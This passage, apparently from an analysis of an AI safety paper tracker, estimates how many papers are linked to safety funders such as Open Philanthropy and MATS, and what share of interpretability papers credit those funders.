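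The true number of linked papers is higher than 150. The search covered only affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that raises the 2026 share only from 16% to 17.5%. Gaps in the curated list could matter more, especially for recent years. The LessWrong history counts 24 safety organisations founded in 2024, and papers from any that are missing from the list would look independent.

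The tracker also misses indirect funding. MATS led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation, and its fellows may thank MATS without mentioning its funders. Even so, for the 2026 share to match the earlier share of one third, the tracker would need to have missed about 170 linked papers from that year, more than it found.

The published totals don't show how many of the linked papers are about interpretability. But even if all 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, were on interpretability, 82% of the 657 interpretability papers would not credit it. If the papers that credit it are spread across topics in the same proportions as all the papers, about 34 interpretability papers (5%) credit it. The tracker's data files are public, so anyone could match the topic and funder labels and check, year by year, whether the share of interpretability papers that acknowledge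 a safety funder rose after that funder's grants.
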